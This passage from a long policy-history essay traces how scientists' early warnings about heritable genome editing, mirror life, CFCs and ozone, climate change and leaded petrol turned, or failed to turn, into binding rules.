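Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child can pass the change on. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for altering DNA. In January 2015 one of its inventors, Jennifer Doudna, gathered a small group in Napa, California, that included Berg and Baltimore, two of Asilomar's organisers. In March the group published an article in *Science* strongly discouraging anyone from using CRISPR to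 make babies while society discussed the matter.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further that year and called for a moratorium, warning that heritable changes could "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). In December the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society, but they did not ask for a ban. In 2017 a committee of the American academies softened the message, reporting that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

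One binding rule did come quickly, in December 2015, when Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that used edited embryos. Since no trial can legally start without going through the agency, this amounted to a ban, although Congress has to renew it with each year's budget. The scientists' warning and the news that April that a Chinese team had edited human embryos in the laboratory may both have contributed, but many members of Congress already opposed research on embryos. Several European countries had banned heritable changes in the 1990s, well before CRISPR, so governments could reach this position without the 2015 warnings.

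The first summit did not stop He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Several American scientists had known something about his plans, but the first summit had not designated anyone they could report him to. Within days of his announcement, UNESCO restated its call for a moratorium (CSSP JNU, 2018).

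Chinese officials halted He's work almost immediately. Investigators found that he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. China's health ministry had told clinics in 2003 not to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but its rule carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court therefore convicted He of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

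China then changed its laws. A new civil code, adopted in May 2020, required research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethical limits. In December 2020 legislators made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that ruled out clinical research on heritable editing.

The criminal law came 25 months after He's announcement and nearly six years after the article in *Science*. The announcement was a focusing event and the more immediate cause. The earlier calls still mattered somewhat, because they had given scientists and officials a shared standard for condemning him at once. Without them, the reaction might have been slower or more divided. They did not prevent the births, because they relied on researchers' voluntary restraint and He was willing to ignore them.

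### A warning about something nobody can make

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

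In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They feared that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise the bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the scientists appealed to groups including other researchers, governments, industry and civil society. It estimates that the ability to create mirror bacteria is at least a decade away.

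*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times) reports that several of the authors had wanted to create mirror organisms until their own analysis changed their minds. The geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, but he later signed the warning (*Biological risk from the mirror world*). Haas expected an epistemic community to change course in this way. However, *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the claim that mirror bacteria would escape immune systems as uncertain, and researchers are seeking funds to test it without working towards a mirror organism.

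In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related projects. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* cites Kate Adamala, who co-wrote the warning, as saying that by late 2025 virtually everyone in the small field had agreed not to create mirror cells.

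Meetings quickly followed the warning. In January 2025 British government advisers held a roundtable, and their note, *Mirror life*, recommended treating single molecules separately from anything that can reproduce. Participants at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed an appeal against creating mirror life. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025, and many thought self-regulation would not be enough. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) records that an American safety meeting supported by NIH drew more than 125 people. The latest large conference took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

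By early October 2026 these talks had led to much advice and one binding rule.

| Body | What it adopted | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy | A refusal to fund work aimed at mirror life | Binds only their own grants |
| UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder | A mention in its guidance on research open to misuse | Guidance |
| UNESCO's bioethics committee | A call for a precautionary global moratorium | Advice |
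| US National Academies | A workshop and published proceedings | No joint recommendation |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | A call for a global forum and agreed "red lines" | Advice |
| US government | A ban on federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Binds recipients of federal money |

The American ban on mirror life came 19 months after the warning in *Science*, compared with 23 months between Berg's letter and the first NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. The ban takes up one footnote in the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens. It is unclear who proposed the footnote, but officials would probably not have thought of it without the warning. The policy itself, though, existed because of Trump's order and, before that, the long argument over influenza and Covid. The scientists had a proposal ready when officials were rewriting the rules for other reasons. Without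 that coincidence, the United States might have only guidance by now, as Britain does.

The rule has large gaps. It does not stop private funders, and it generally allows work done entirely on computers. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has passed a law against research on mirror life.

### How the conditions compare with 1975

The biologists of 1975 worked under unusually favourable conditions, and the later cases shared only some of them.

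| | Genetic engineering, 1975 | Influenza, 2012 | Edited babies, 2015 | Mirror life, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A small but growing field | Few specialised laboratories | Any laboratory or clinic skilled with embryos | Nobody yet |
| Main funders | NIH | NIH, even for some work abroad | Many, including private ones | Public bodies in several countries |
| Commercial stakes | Small but rising | Small | Potentially large | Small for organisms, larger for molecules |
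| Agreement among scientists | Broad | Deep division | Broad on "not yet", little on "never" | Broad on organisms, less on components |

The government stopped some influenza research in 2014 and 2025 by withholding funding. Influenza researchers should have been the easiest to control, since there were few of them and one agency provided much of their money. But the experts never agreed on which experiments were too dangerous, so the rules changed with each administration.

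Geneticists, by contrast, almost all agreed that it was too early to edit babies, but no funder could enforce this because He Jiankui could pay for the work himself and recruit parents privately. The comparison suggests that Asilomar worked because the scientists broadly agreed and a single agency could hold them to it. Four cases are too few to establish this, especially since they also differ in how dangerous the work was and how much publicity it received.

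NIH could also relax its early rules as evidence of safety accumulated. This approach suits a danger whose early signs are small and reversible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that it would not work for mirror life, because the first successful experiment might produce an organism that nobody could contain. If they are right about the danger, following Collingridge's advice to prefer mistakes that people can correct would mean not trying to create mirror life at all.

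### Is mirror life the best test so far?

Mirror life is arguably the clearest test of early engagement in this field. The influenza researchers paused after two teams had made the viruses, and geneticists asked for restraint when genome editing was already a working technique. Scientists warned about mirror life when the technology was at least ten years away, and no mirror organism has escaped or hurt anyone. If governments now restrict such work, they will not be reacting to an accident with it. Officials also have time to write rules before companies or laboratories invest heavily.

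One objection is that scientists and governments give up very little by not creating mirror life. WHO finds few foreseeable benefits in it beyond satisfying curiosity, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it. Promising not to do something that nobody will be able to do for a decade is also easier than stopping an experiment in progress. On this view, we could learn little from early success with mirror life about governing technologies that people badly want.

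The reply is largely right, but it somewhat understates the warning's effect. Several scientists gave up an ambition of their own, and a government that had funded work on mirror cells in 2019 banned such funding in 2026. The warning is the most likely cause of both changes. Its timing also helped make restraint easy, since a lobby for mirror organisms might have formed by 2035. Supporters of early engagement can fairly count this in its favour, but they cannot assume it would work equally well where companies have already seen the profits.

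It is also too soon to know whether the rules have prevented any harm. Nobody would have made a mirror organism by 2026 even without a warning, so compliance so far is weak evidence that the rules work. If none exists in 2040, that may be because the work was too hard. The RAND researchers expect that some people may try to make one anyway, because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk, or want a weapon.

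Whether to make a mirror ribosome is a harder decision. This component could make mirror proteins in bulk, which would help manufacturers but also bring mirror life closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Others want it for producing drugs. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, argued for narrow red lines over sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A red line that covers only whole organisms is easier to agree on, but it would leave laboratories free to develop the parts.

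## Why did warnings about ozone bring binding limits sooner than warnings about climate?

Unlike mirror bacteria, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and fossil fuels were already on sale when scientists warned about their effects. Chemists warned in 1974 about CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, when most of the world already ran on coal, oil and gas. In both cases scientists briefed officials for years. Governments agreed on binding limits for CFCs in 1987 and have since phased out almost all ozone-destroying chemicals. They first agreed on binding limits for greenhouse gases in 1997, for industrialised countries only, and the world now emits about 50 per cent more carbon dioxide than in 1990.

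### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly between 15 and 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Less ozone means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use indoors. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere over several years, and strong ultraviolet light there breaks off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

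Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom from a CFC takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine is unchanged and can react again, so one atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The main CFCs last 50 to 100 years, so the damage continues for decades after people stop releasing them.

### One easy rule, then a stall

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. They called for an end to CFC releases that September and testified to Congress in December. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health.

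More than half of the CFCs used in the United States went into spray cans. Within about a year of the ozone warning, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol cans, said it would stop using CFCs and Oregon banned them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. A federal ban on all but essential aerosol uses took effect in October 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules. Scientists' warnings are the most plausible cause of these restrictions, since nobody else had objected to the sprays. But the ban was also cheap, because other propellants cost less than CFCs and many customers had already switched, and officials regarded hairspray as a luxury.

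The campaign stalled over refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts, which were harder to change. World production of CFCs recovered as these uses grew, and by 1984 it was higher than before the aerosol bans. The science also came to seem less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent, but it lowered its estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The Reagan administration let a proposal to limit the remaining uses lapse. DuPont, which according to Dialogue Earth had about a quarter of the world market, largely stopped its research on substitutes.

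Rowland and his colleagues had kept warning people, but anyone judging their work in 1984 would have concluded that a decade of engagement had produced one easy rule and then failed.

### Vienna, the hole and Montreal

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had meanwhile brought governments together to negotiate. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home. In March 1985 the governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits. They also agreed to keep negotiating about CFCs.

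Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. Researchers later worked out that icy clouds in the polar winter turn harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which rapidly destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

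It is hard to establish how much the Antarctic ozone hole affected the negotiations, though it seems the obvious focusing event. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the hole did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Delegates therefore could not treat it as proof, but it probably made them more willing to guard against a danger they did not fully understand. The Vienna meeting had already scheduled the next round of talks, so an agreement, perhaps a weaker one, might have followed without the hole.

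Benedick also recalled an unexpected late dispute inside the Reagan administration. The interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted strong limits.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20 per cent below that level from 1993 and 50 per cent below from 1998. Developing countries got ten more years. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members could also vote to tighten the limits on listed chemicals without each country having to ratify the change. The treaty was signed a few weeks before scientists released aircraft measurements from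 Antarctica that tied the ozone hole firmly to chlorine.

### How the members tightened the limits

The 1987 cuts alone would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept accumulating. The treaty worked because its members kept revising it. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) calls this design "start and strengthen".

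| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | An end to CFCs by 2000, and a fund to help poorer countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | An end to CFCs by 1996 in richer countries, and limits on HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage |
| 1999, Beijing | Another ozone-destroying chemical added |
| 2007, Montreal | An earlier end to HCFCs |
| 2016, Kigali | Cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

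IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes three expert panels that advise the members of the Montreal Protocol. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, another assesses the effects of extra ultraviolet light, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel works out where substitutes can replace a chemical, and how soon. Many of this last panel's experts have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, but these experts know whether a substitute works, and those from rival firms can correct one another. Canan and colleagues report that the panels' advice reached governments unedited.

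By November 2026 the treaty's members had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, following an executive summary, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

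The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual winds. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Few other cases in this history have such evidence of avoided harm.

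The treaty exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use to make other products, because negotiators assumed only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty's members discussed the exemption in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

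### Warnings about carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off, so more of it makes the surface warmer. President Johnson mentioned rising carbon dioxide in a message to Congress in February 1965. That November, a panel of his science advisers warned him that burning fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000. The panel suggested studying ways to counteract the warming, such as floating reflective particles on the sea, but did not suggest burning less fuel.

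In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the forecasts of warming were sound. A group under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The best estimate has barely changed since. The report's foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

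Scientists from 29 countries met at Villach, Austria, in October 1985, seven months after governments signed the ozone convention in Vienna. UNEP co-sponsored the meeting. The scientists counted other greenhouse gases, including CFCs, along with carbon dioxide, and concluded that the combined warming in the first half of the 21st century could exceed any in human history. They urged governments to start considering a treaty.

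Governments responded to the climate warnings in 1988 by creating the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews published research but does none of its own. Every few years, hundreds of scientists, most of them nominated by governments, assess this research, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This process makes the summary hard for governments to disown, but it is slow and lets any delegation press for softer wording. The IPCC describes policy options without recommending any, whereas the ozone treaty's technology panel could tell governments when they could stop using a particular solvent. The IPCC has still become the usual model for international scientific advice, including for the International AI Safety Report and the UN's panel on AI.

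Three treaties followed:

- The 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change set richer countries the aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000, but did not bind them to it.
- The 1997 Kyoto Protocol bound industrialised countries to an average cut of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it.
- Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country must submit a plan, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

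The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, expects total carbon dioxide emissions to rise from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026, according to ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026) reports from the same study that the 2026 figure is 51 per cent above the 1990 level. Growth has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent over the past decade, and 40 countries have cut emissions while their economies grew. Emissions might therefore have risen further without the warnings and treaties, though cheaper solar power and slower economic growth would also explain some of the change.

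### How large is the difference in timing?

| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| First warning here to a government | 1974 | 1965 |
| Treaty without limits | 1985 | 1992 |
| First binding limits agreed | 1987 | 1997 |
| Limits in force | 1989 | 2005 |

Binding limits came 13 years after the 1974 ozone warning and 32 years after the 1965 climate warning. But the 1965 advisers did not ask anyone to cut emissions. Scientists first jointly urged governments to consider a climate treaty at Villach in 1985, and the Kyoto Protocol followed 12 years later. Whether ozone warnings led to limits faster therefore depends partly on which climate warning counts as the first.

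The treaties differ much more clearly in what they required. The Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals bound nearly every country within a few years and were tightened until use of the chemicals had almost ended. The Kyoto Protocol required a small cut in emissions from some countries, and its successor, the Paris Agreement, dropped binding emissions targets.

### Experts inside government

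Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with influencing when governments regulated CFCs and how strictly. Its members persuaded individuals and took over some of the decision-making channels. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists people Haas counted as members, including Rowland and Molina, Robert Watson at NASA, and Benedick at the State Department.

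The dates fit this account quite well. The United States pushed hardest for limits in 1986 and 1987, when members of the community held influential posts. American policy had stalled earlier in the decade, when the EPA's leaders were hostile to new rules. Britain and France, where scientists had less influence on the ministries in charge, resisted strong limits for longer. But both countries also had large CFC producers to protect, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of scientists' influence from that of commercial interests.

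Climate is a harder test for Haas's explanation. Scientists worked on it inside NASA, UNEP and national academies from the 1970s onwards, and some of them had also worked on ozone. Watson, who organised the main ozone assessments of the 1980s, chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002, and he is unlikely to have become worse at explaining science to governments. Experts in the right posts may have been necessary for the ozone treaty, but they were not enough to produce a comparable one on climate.

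Many accounts of the ozone treaty also come from people who negotiated it or helped carry it out, so they warrant the same caution as memoirs. These people include Benedick and contributors to the journal issue that Canan and colleagues introduce.

### Substitutes and the companies that made them

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, put more weight on formal assessments in his 2003 history of the ozone negotiations. In his account, an international scientific assessment in the mid-1980s narrowed disagreement about the danger, and assessments of substitute technologies then ended the deadlock over how far to cut CFCs. Until companies and governments studied the alternatives together, producers could say CFCs were irreplaceable, and officials could not check the claim.

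The technology panel cannot explain the first cuts, because it began work after governments had signed the protocol. It explains the later tightening much better. In its first report, in 1989, the panel found that countries could eliminate at least 95 per cent of the five CFCs by 2000. In 1990, countries agreed in London to eliminate them completely by that date. But the science had also become firmer between 1987 and 1990, so the panel was not the only change.

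Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion suited a technological solution, which gave companies a central role. He disputes the usual account that governments set a standard and industry then adapts. CFCs earned DuPont only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and the company could expect to sell substitutes at a higher price. DuPont also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave foreign competitors unregulated. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits, saying that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

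This explains why DuPont could afford to accept limits better than it explains when DuPont accepted them. On 4 March 1988 its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as Antarctica, and that CFCs were the likely cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its costs and patents can hardly have changed in those 20 days. The scientists' report probably changed its position, though a company with no substitute to sell might have reacted differently.

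Cheap substitutes were also partly a result of regulation. DuPont had identified some of the chemicals in the 1970s, but nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. Dialogue Earth credits "no-regrets" policies, those worth adopting however the scientific doubts turned out, with helping to bring about the substitutes. Low cost is therefore not a wholly separate explanation, because earlier rules and the expectation of new ones helped to lower it. Decades of government subsidies also helped lower the cost of solar panels and wind turbines, but this took much longer and involved a far larger industry.

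### How experts presented the danger

Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the people who translated the science for officials affected what governments thought it implied. Officials at the EPA, for example, turned attention from predicted ozone loss, which changed with every new model, to the amount of chlorine in the air.

The size of the cut needed was simple to calculate. If a gas survives for about 100 years, roughly 1 per cent of it breaks down each year. To hold the total steady, people can release only as much as breaks down, and by the 1980s they were releasing several times that. EPA analysts calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop the increase. A freeze on emissions had sounded cautious, but the calculation made clear that it would let chlorine keep rising.

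Litfin's argument helps to explain why delegates accepted deep cuts before they understood the Antarctic ozone hole. The argument is hard to test against dates, because ways of presenting a problem change gradually and several were in use at once. The climate case suggests a limit to it. In 1990 the IPCC made the same kind of calculation and found that holding carbon dioxide concentrations steady would need an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent. Governments therefore knew as clearly as they had for ozone what stabilising the atmosphere required, but the treaty they signed two years later set no binding limits.

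### Two problems of very different size

About two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and fewer than ten chemicals were at issue at first. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy in 1990. Governments could phase out CFCs without giving up refrigeration, but they had no comparably cheap way to replace coal, oil and gas.

In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol and the Kyoto Protocol for the United States. Official estimates from the 1980s put the American cost of Montreal at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than $3 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. A leading estimate for Kyoto put the American cost at $325 billion and the benefit at $12 billion. The Kyoto figures are open to challenge because they depend on how much weight economists give to harm in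 the distant future, and later studies have found larger climate damage. But officials at the time were working with estimates like these.

Sunstein also found that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. A country that cuts carbon dioxide alone bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so each government has a reason to wait for the others, which scientists could describe but not remove.

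Engagement of similar length and quality did not produce similar results for ozone and climate. Climate scientists started earlier and built a larger advisory body, but binding limits came later. The cost of acting and the number of people who stand to lose must matter a great deal. They may matter more than anything scientists do, but two cases cannot establish that, because ozone and climate differ in nearly every other respect too. The comparison also cannot show that engagement was wasted on climate, or that governments would have protected the ozone layer without it. When Farman found the ozone hole, he could connect it to CFCs because chemists had worked out the danger 11 years earlier, and negotiators already had a convention to build on. Without the 1974 warning, research into the hole's cause and negotiations over CFCs would probably have started later.

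HFCs allow a narrower comparison because they do almost no harm to ozone and are dangerous only as greenhouse gases. Climate scientists assessed them in the same IPCC reports as carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol had covered them only as part of industrialised countries' overall targets. In 2016, a year after governments in Paris had declined to bind themselves to emissions targets, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed at Kigali to cut HFCs on a fixed schedule that included developing countries. IISD reports that this should avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming, on top of the up to 1°C that the original ozone measures should avert by 2050. One expert, described as a dissenter in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, thinks the Montreal Protocol's success casts doubt on the integrated approach to climate change. For HFCs, unlike coal, governments had a short list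 of chemicals, manufacturers with substitutes to sell, and a fund and technical panel that had worked for 25 years.

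## What happened when early warnings were overruled, ignored or wrong?

The chemists who warned about CFCs worked at a university, and much of their supporting evidence came from researchers whom the manufacturers did not control. The companies that sold leaded petrol, by contrast, paid for most of the research on its safety. Scientists warned the American government before the fuel went on sale and later argued their case to officials in person, but federal limits did not come for about fifty years. People who remember mainly the successes overlook cases like this one, as well as warnings that turned out to be wrong.

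### A warning before the first sale

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", the uneven burning that wastes power. This let carmakers build faster, more powerful cars. Doctors had long known that lead was a poison. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses letters in government archives to reconstruct the dispute that followed. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". Several people had already suffered severe lead poisoning while making the compound, and Clark expected lead dust to linger near the ground in busy streets.

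One senior official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether the fuel was dangerous. He suggested getting data from the industry instead. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then wrote to the chairman of DuPont, which was going to make the compound. Midgley answered that nobody had experimental data, but that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. The fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923.

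### Who controlled the evidence

GM expected people to distrust its own study of the lead additive, so in September 1923 it agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines to do one. The Bureau promised not to give newspapers progress reports. In June 1924 GM added the condition that it could comment on and criticize every manuscript before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, a new company that sold the additive, asked for the right to approve the manuscripts as well. The Bureau accepted, which let a private company veto the publication of government research on its own product. Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their letters to one another in case a newspaper got hold of one.

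In the last week of October 1924, tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in Elizabeth, New Jersey. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. A supervisor said the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Reporters then learned of deaths at GM's research site in Ohio and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey. The *New York Times* found that the DuPont plant had had more than 300 cases of lead poisoning in two years. Workers called the plant "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned colleagues snatched at imaginary insects.

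New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth worker died, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that exhaust from the fuel posed little danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected that GM was paying for the work and that the experiments could not settle the real question.

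Regulatory capture worked here mainly through experts. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, was known as an independent specialist in industrial disease, but he was also a consultant to Ethyl. While advising the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group that opposed the fuel, he secretly sent its criticisms to federal officials so they could prepare replies. He also wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* claiming that reports from health officials confirmed the fuel's "complete safety". Readers would have taken this for the profession's opinion. In private, Hayhurst agreed with a colleague who thought lead should not be in the human body, but he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

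### The conference of May 1925

*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. On 20 May the Surgeon General brought companies, trade unionists and scientists together in Washington.

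Frank Howard, representing Ethyl, called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. He asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Midgley blamed the workers' deaths on carelessness. Kovarik writes in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (2005) that industry executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead. Some oil companies were already selling high-octane petrol without lead, according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*.

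Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, replied that a factory might control its own conditions, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson thought the companies should bear the burden of proof. He had written privately that he hoped such a substance "can not be introduced for general use until it is proved harmless".

Most of the other public health experts disagreed with those who warned against leaded petrol. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, said that statistics from large cities gave a health commissioner no reason to ban the fuel. He was right about the statistics, but a slow poison would not have affected them yet. Hayhurst pointed out privately that the argument for keeping lead away from the general public might also apply to petrol itself. Henderson's standard had the same problem, because ordinary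 petrol could not have met a strict demand for proof that it was harmless.

The opponents still achieved more than most scientists who warn governments. Ethyl announced it was suspending production and sales, and production stopped for over nine months. The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of leading scientists to investigate. Hamilton, who remembered having to plead with junior staff at munitions companies, thought the meeting was great progress.

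### A seven-month inquiry into a slow poison

The committee studied 252 people. It compared 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with 57 who did not, and with 61 workers in two factories that had serious lead dust. Seven months after the conference, it reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, as long as regulations controlled its sale and use.

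The committee's members knew how little they had tested, and many considered their own study "half baked", according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*. They had found small amounts of lead stored in some people's bodies. They warned that this might lead to chronic disease over a longer time, and that conditions might become more dangerous if the fuel came into wide use. They urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research.

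The government did not continue the research. Robert Kehoe, a scientific consultant to the industry, argued that the industry should pay for any further studies, under Public Health Service supervision, because the committee had found no immediate danger. He carried out those studies for Ethyl and reported in 1928 that he had found no evidence of a hazard.

### Half a century of industry research

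Kehoe, at the University of Cincinnati, and other industry-funded scientists dominated research on lead and health for decades. He argued that everyone naturally had some lead in the body, that the body excreted it, and that it did no harm below a threshold well above what most people carried. Anyone who disagreed had to find illness in the general public, and few people outside the industry had the money to look for it. Kovarik describes these scientists as "guardians" of the criteria for judging lead's effects.

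Besides money, measurement was an obstacle. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that methods for measuring small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Independent researchers might therefore have failed to settle the question in the 1930s, although they would have had more reason than Ethyl to develop better methods.

In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the amounts of lead Kehoe considered normal were far above natural levels, because industry had already contaminated nearly everyone. If so, Kehoe had been comparing exposed people with other exposed people. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes the two men as the dominant figures in the early struggle over airborne lead, and Kehoe as the industry's designated spokesman.

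In February 1972 the EPA proposed its first health-based limit on lead in petrol. It interpreted the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm, which brought the burden of proof closer to the one Henderson wanted. The official who wrote the proposal still struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. A federal appeals court upheld the EPA's approach in 1976.

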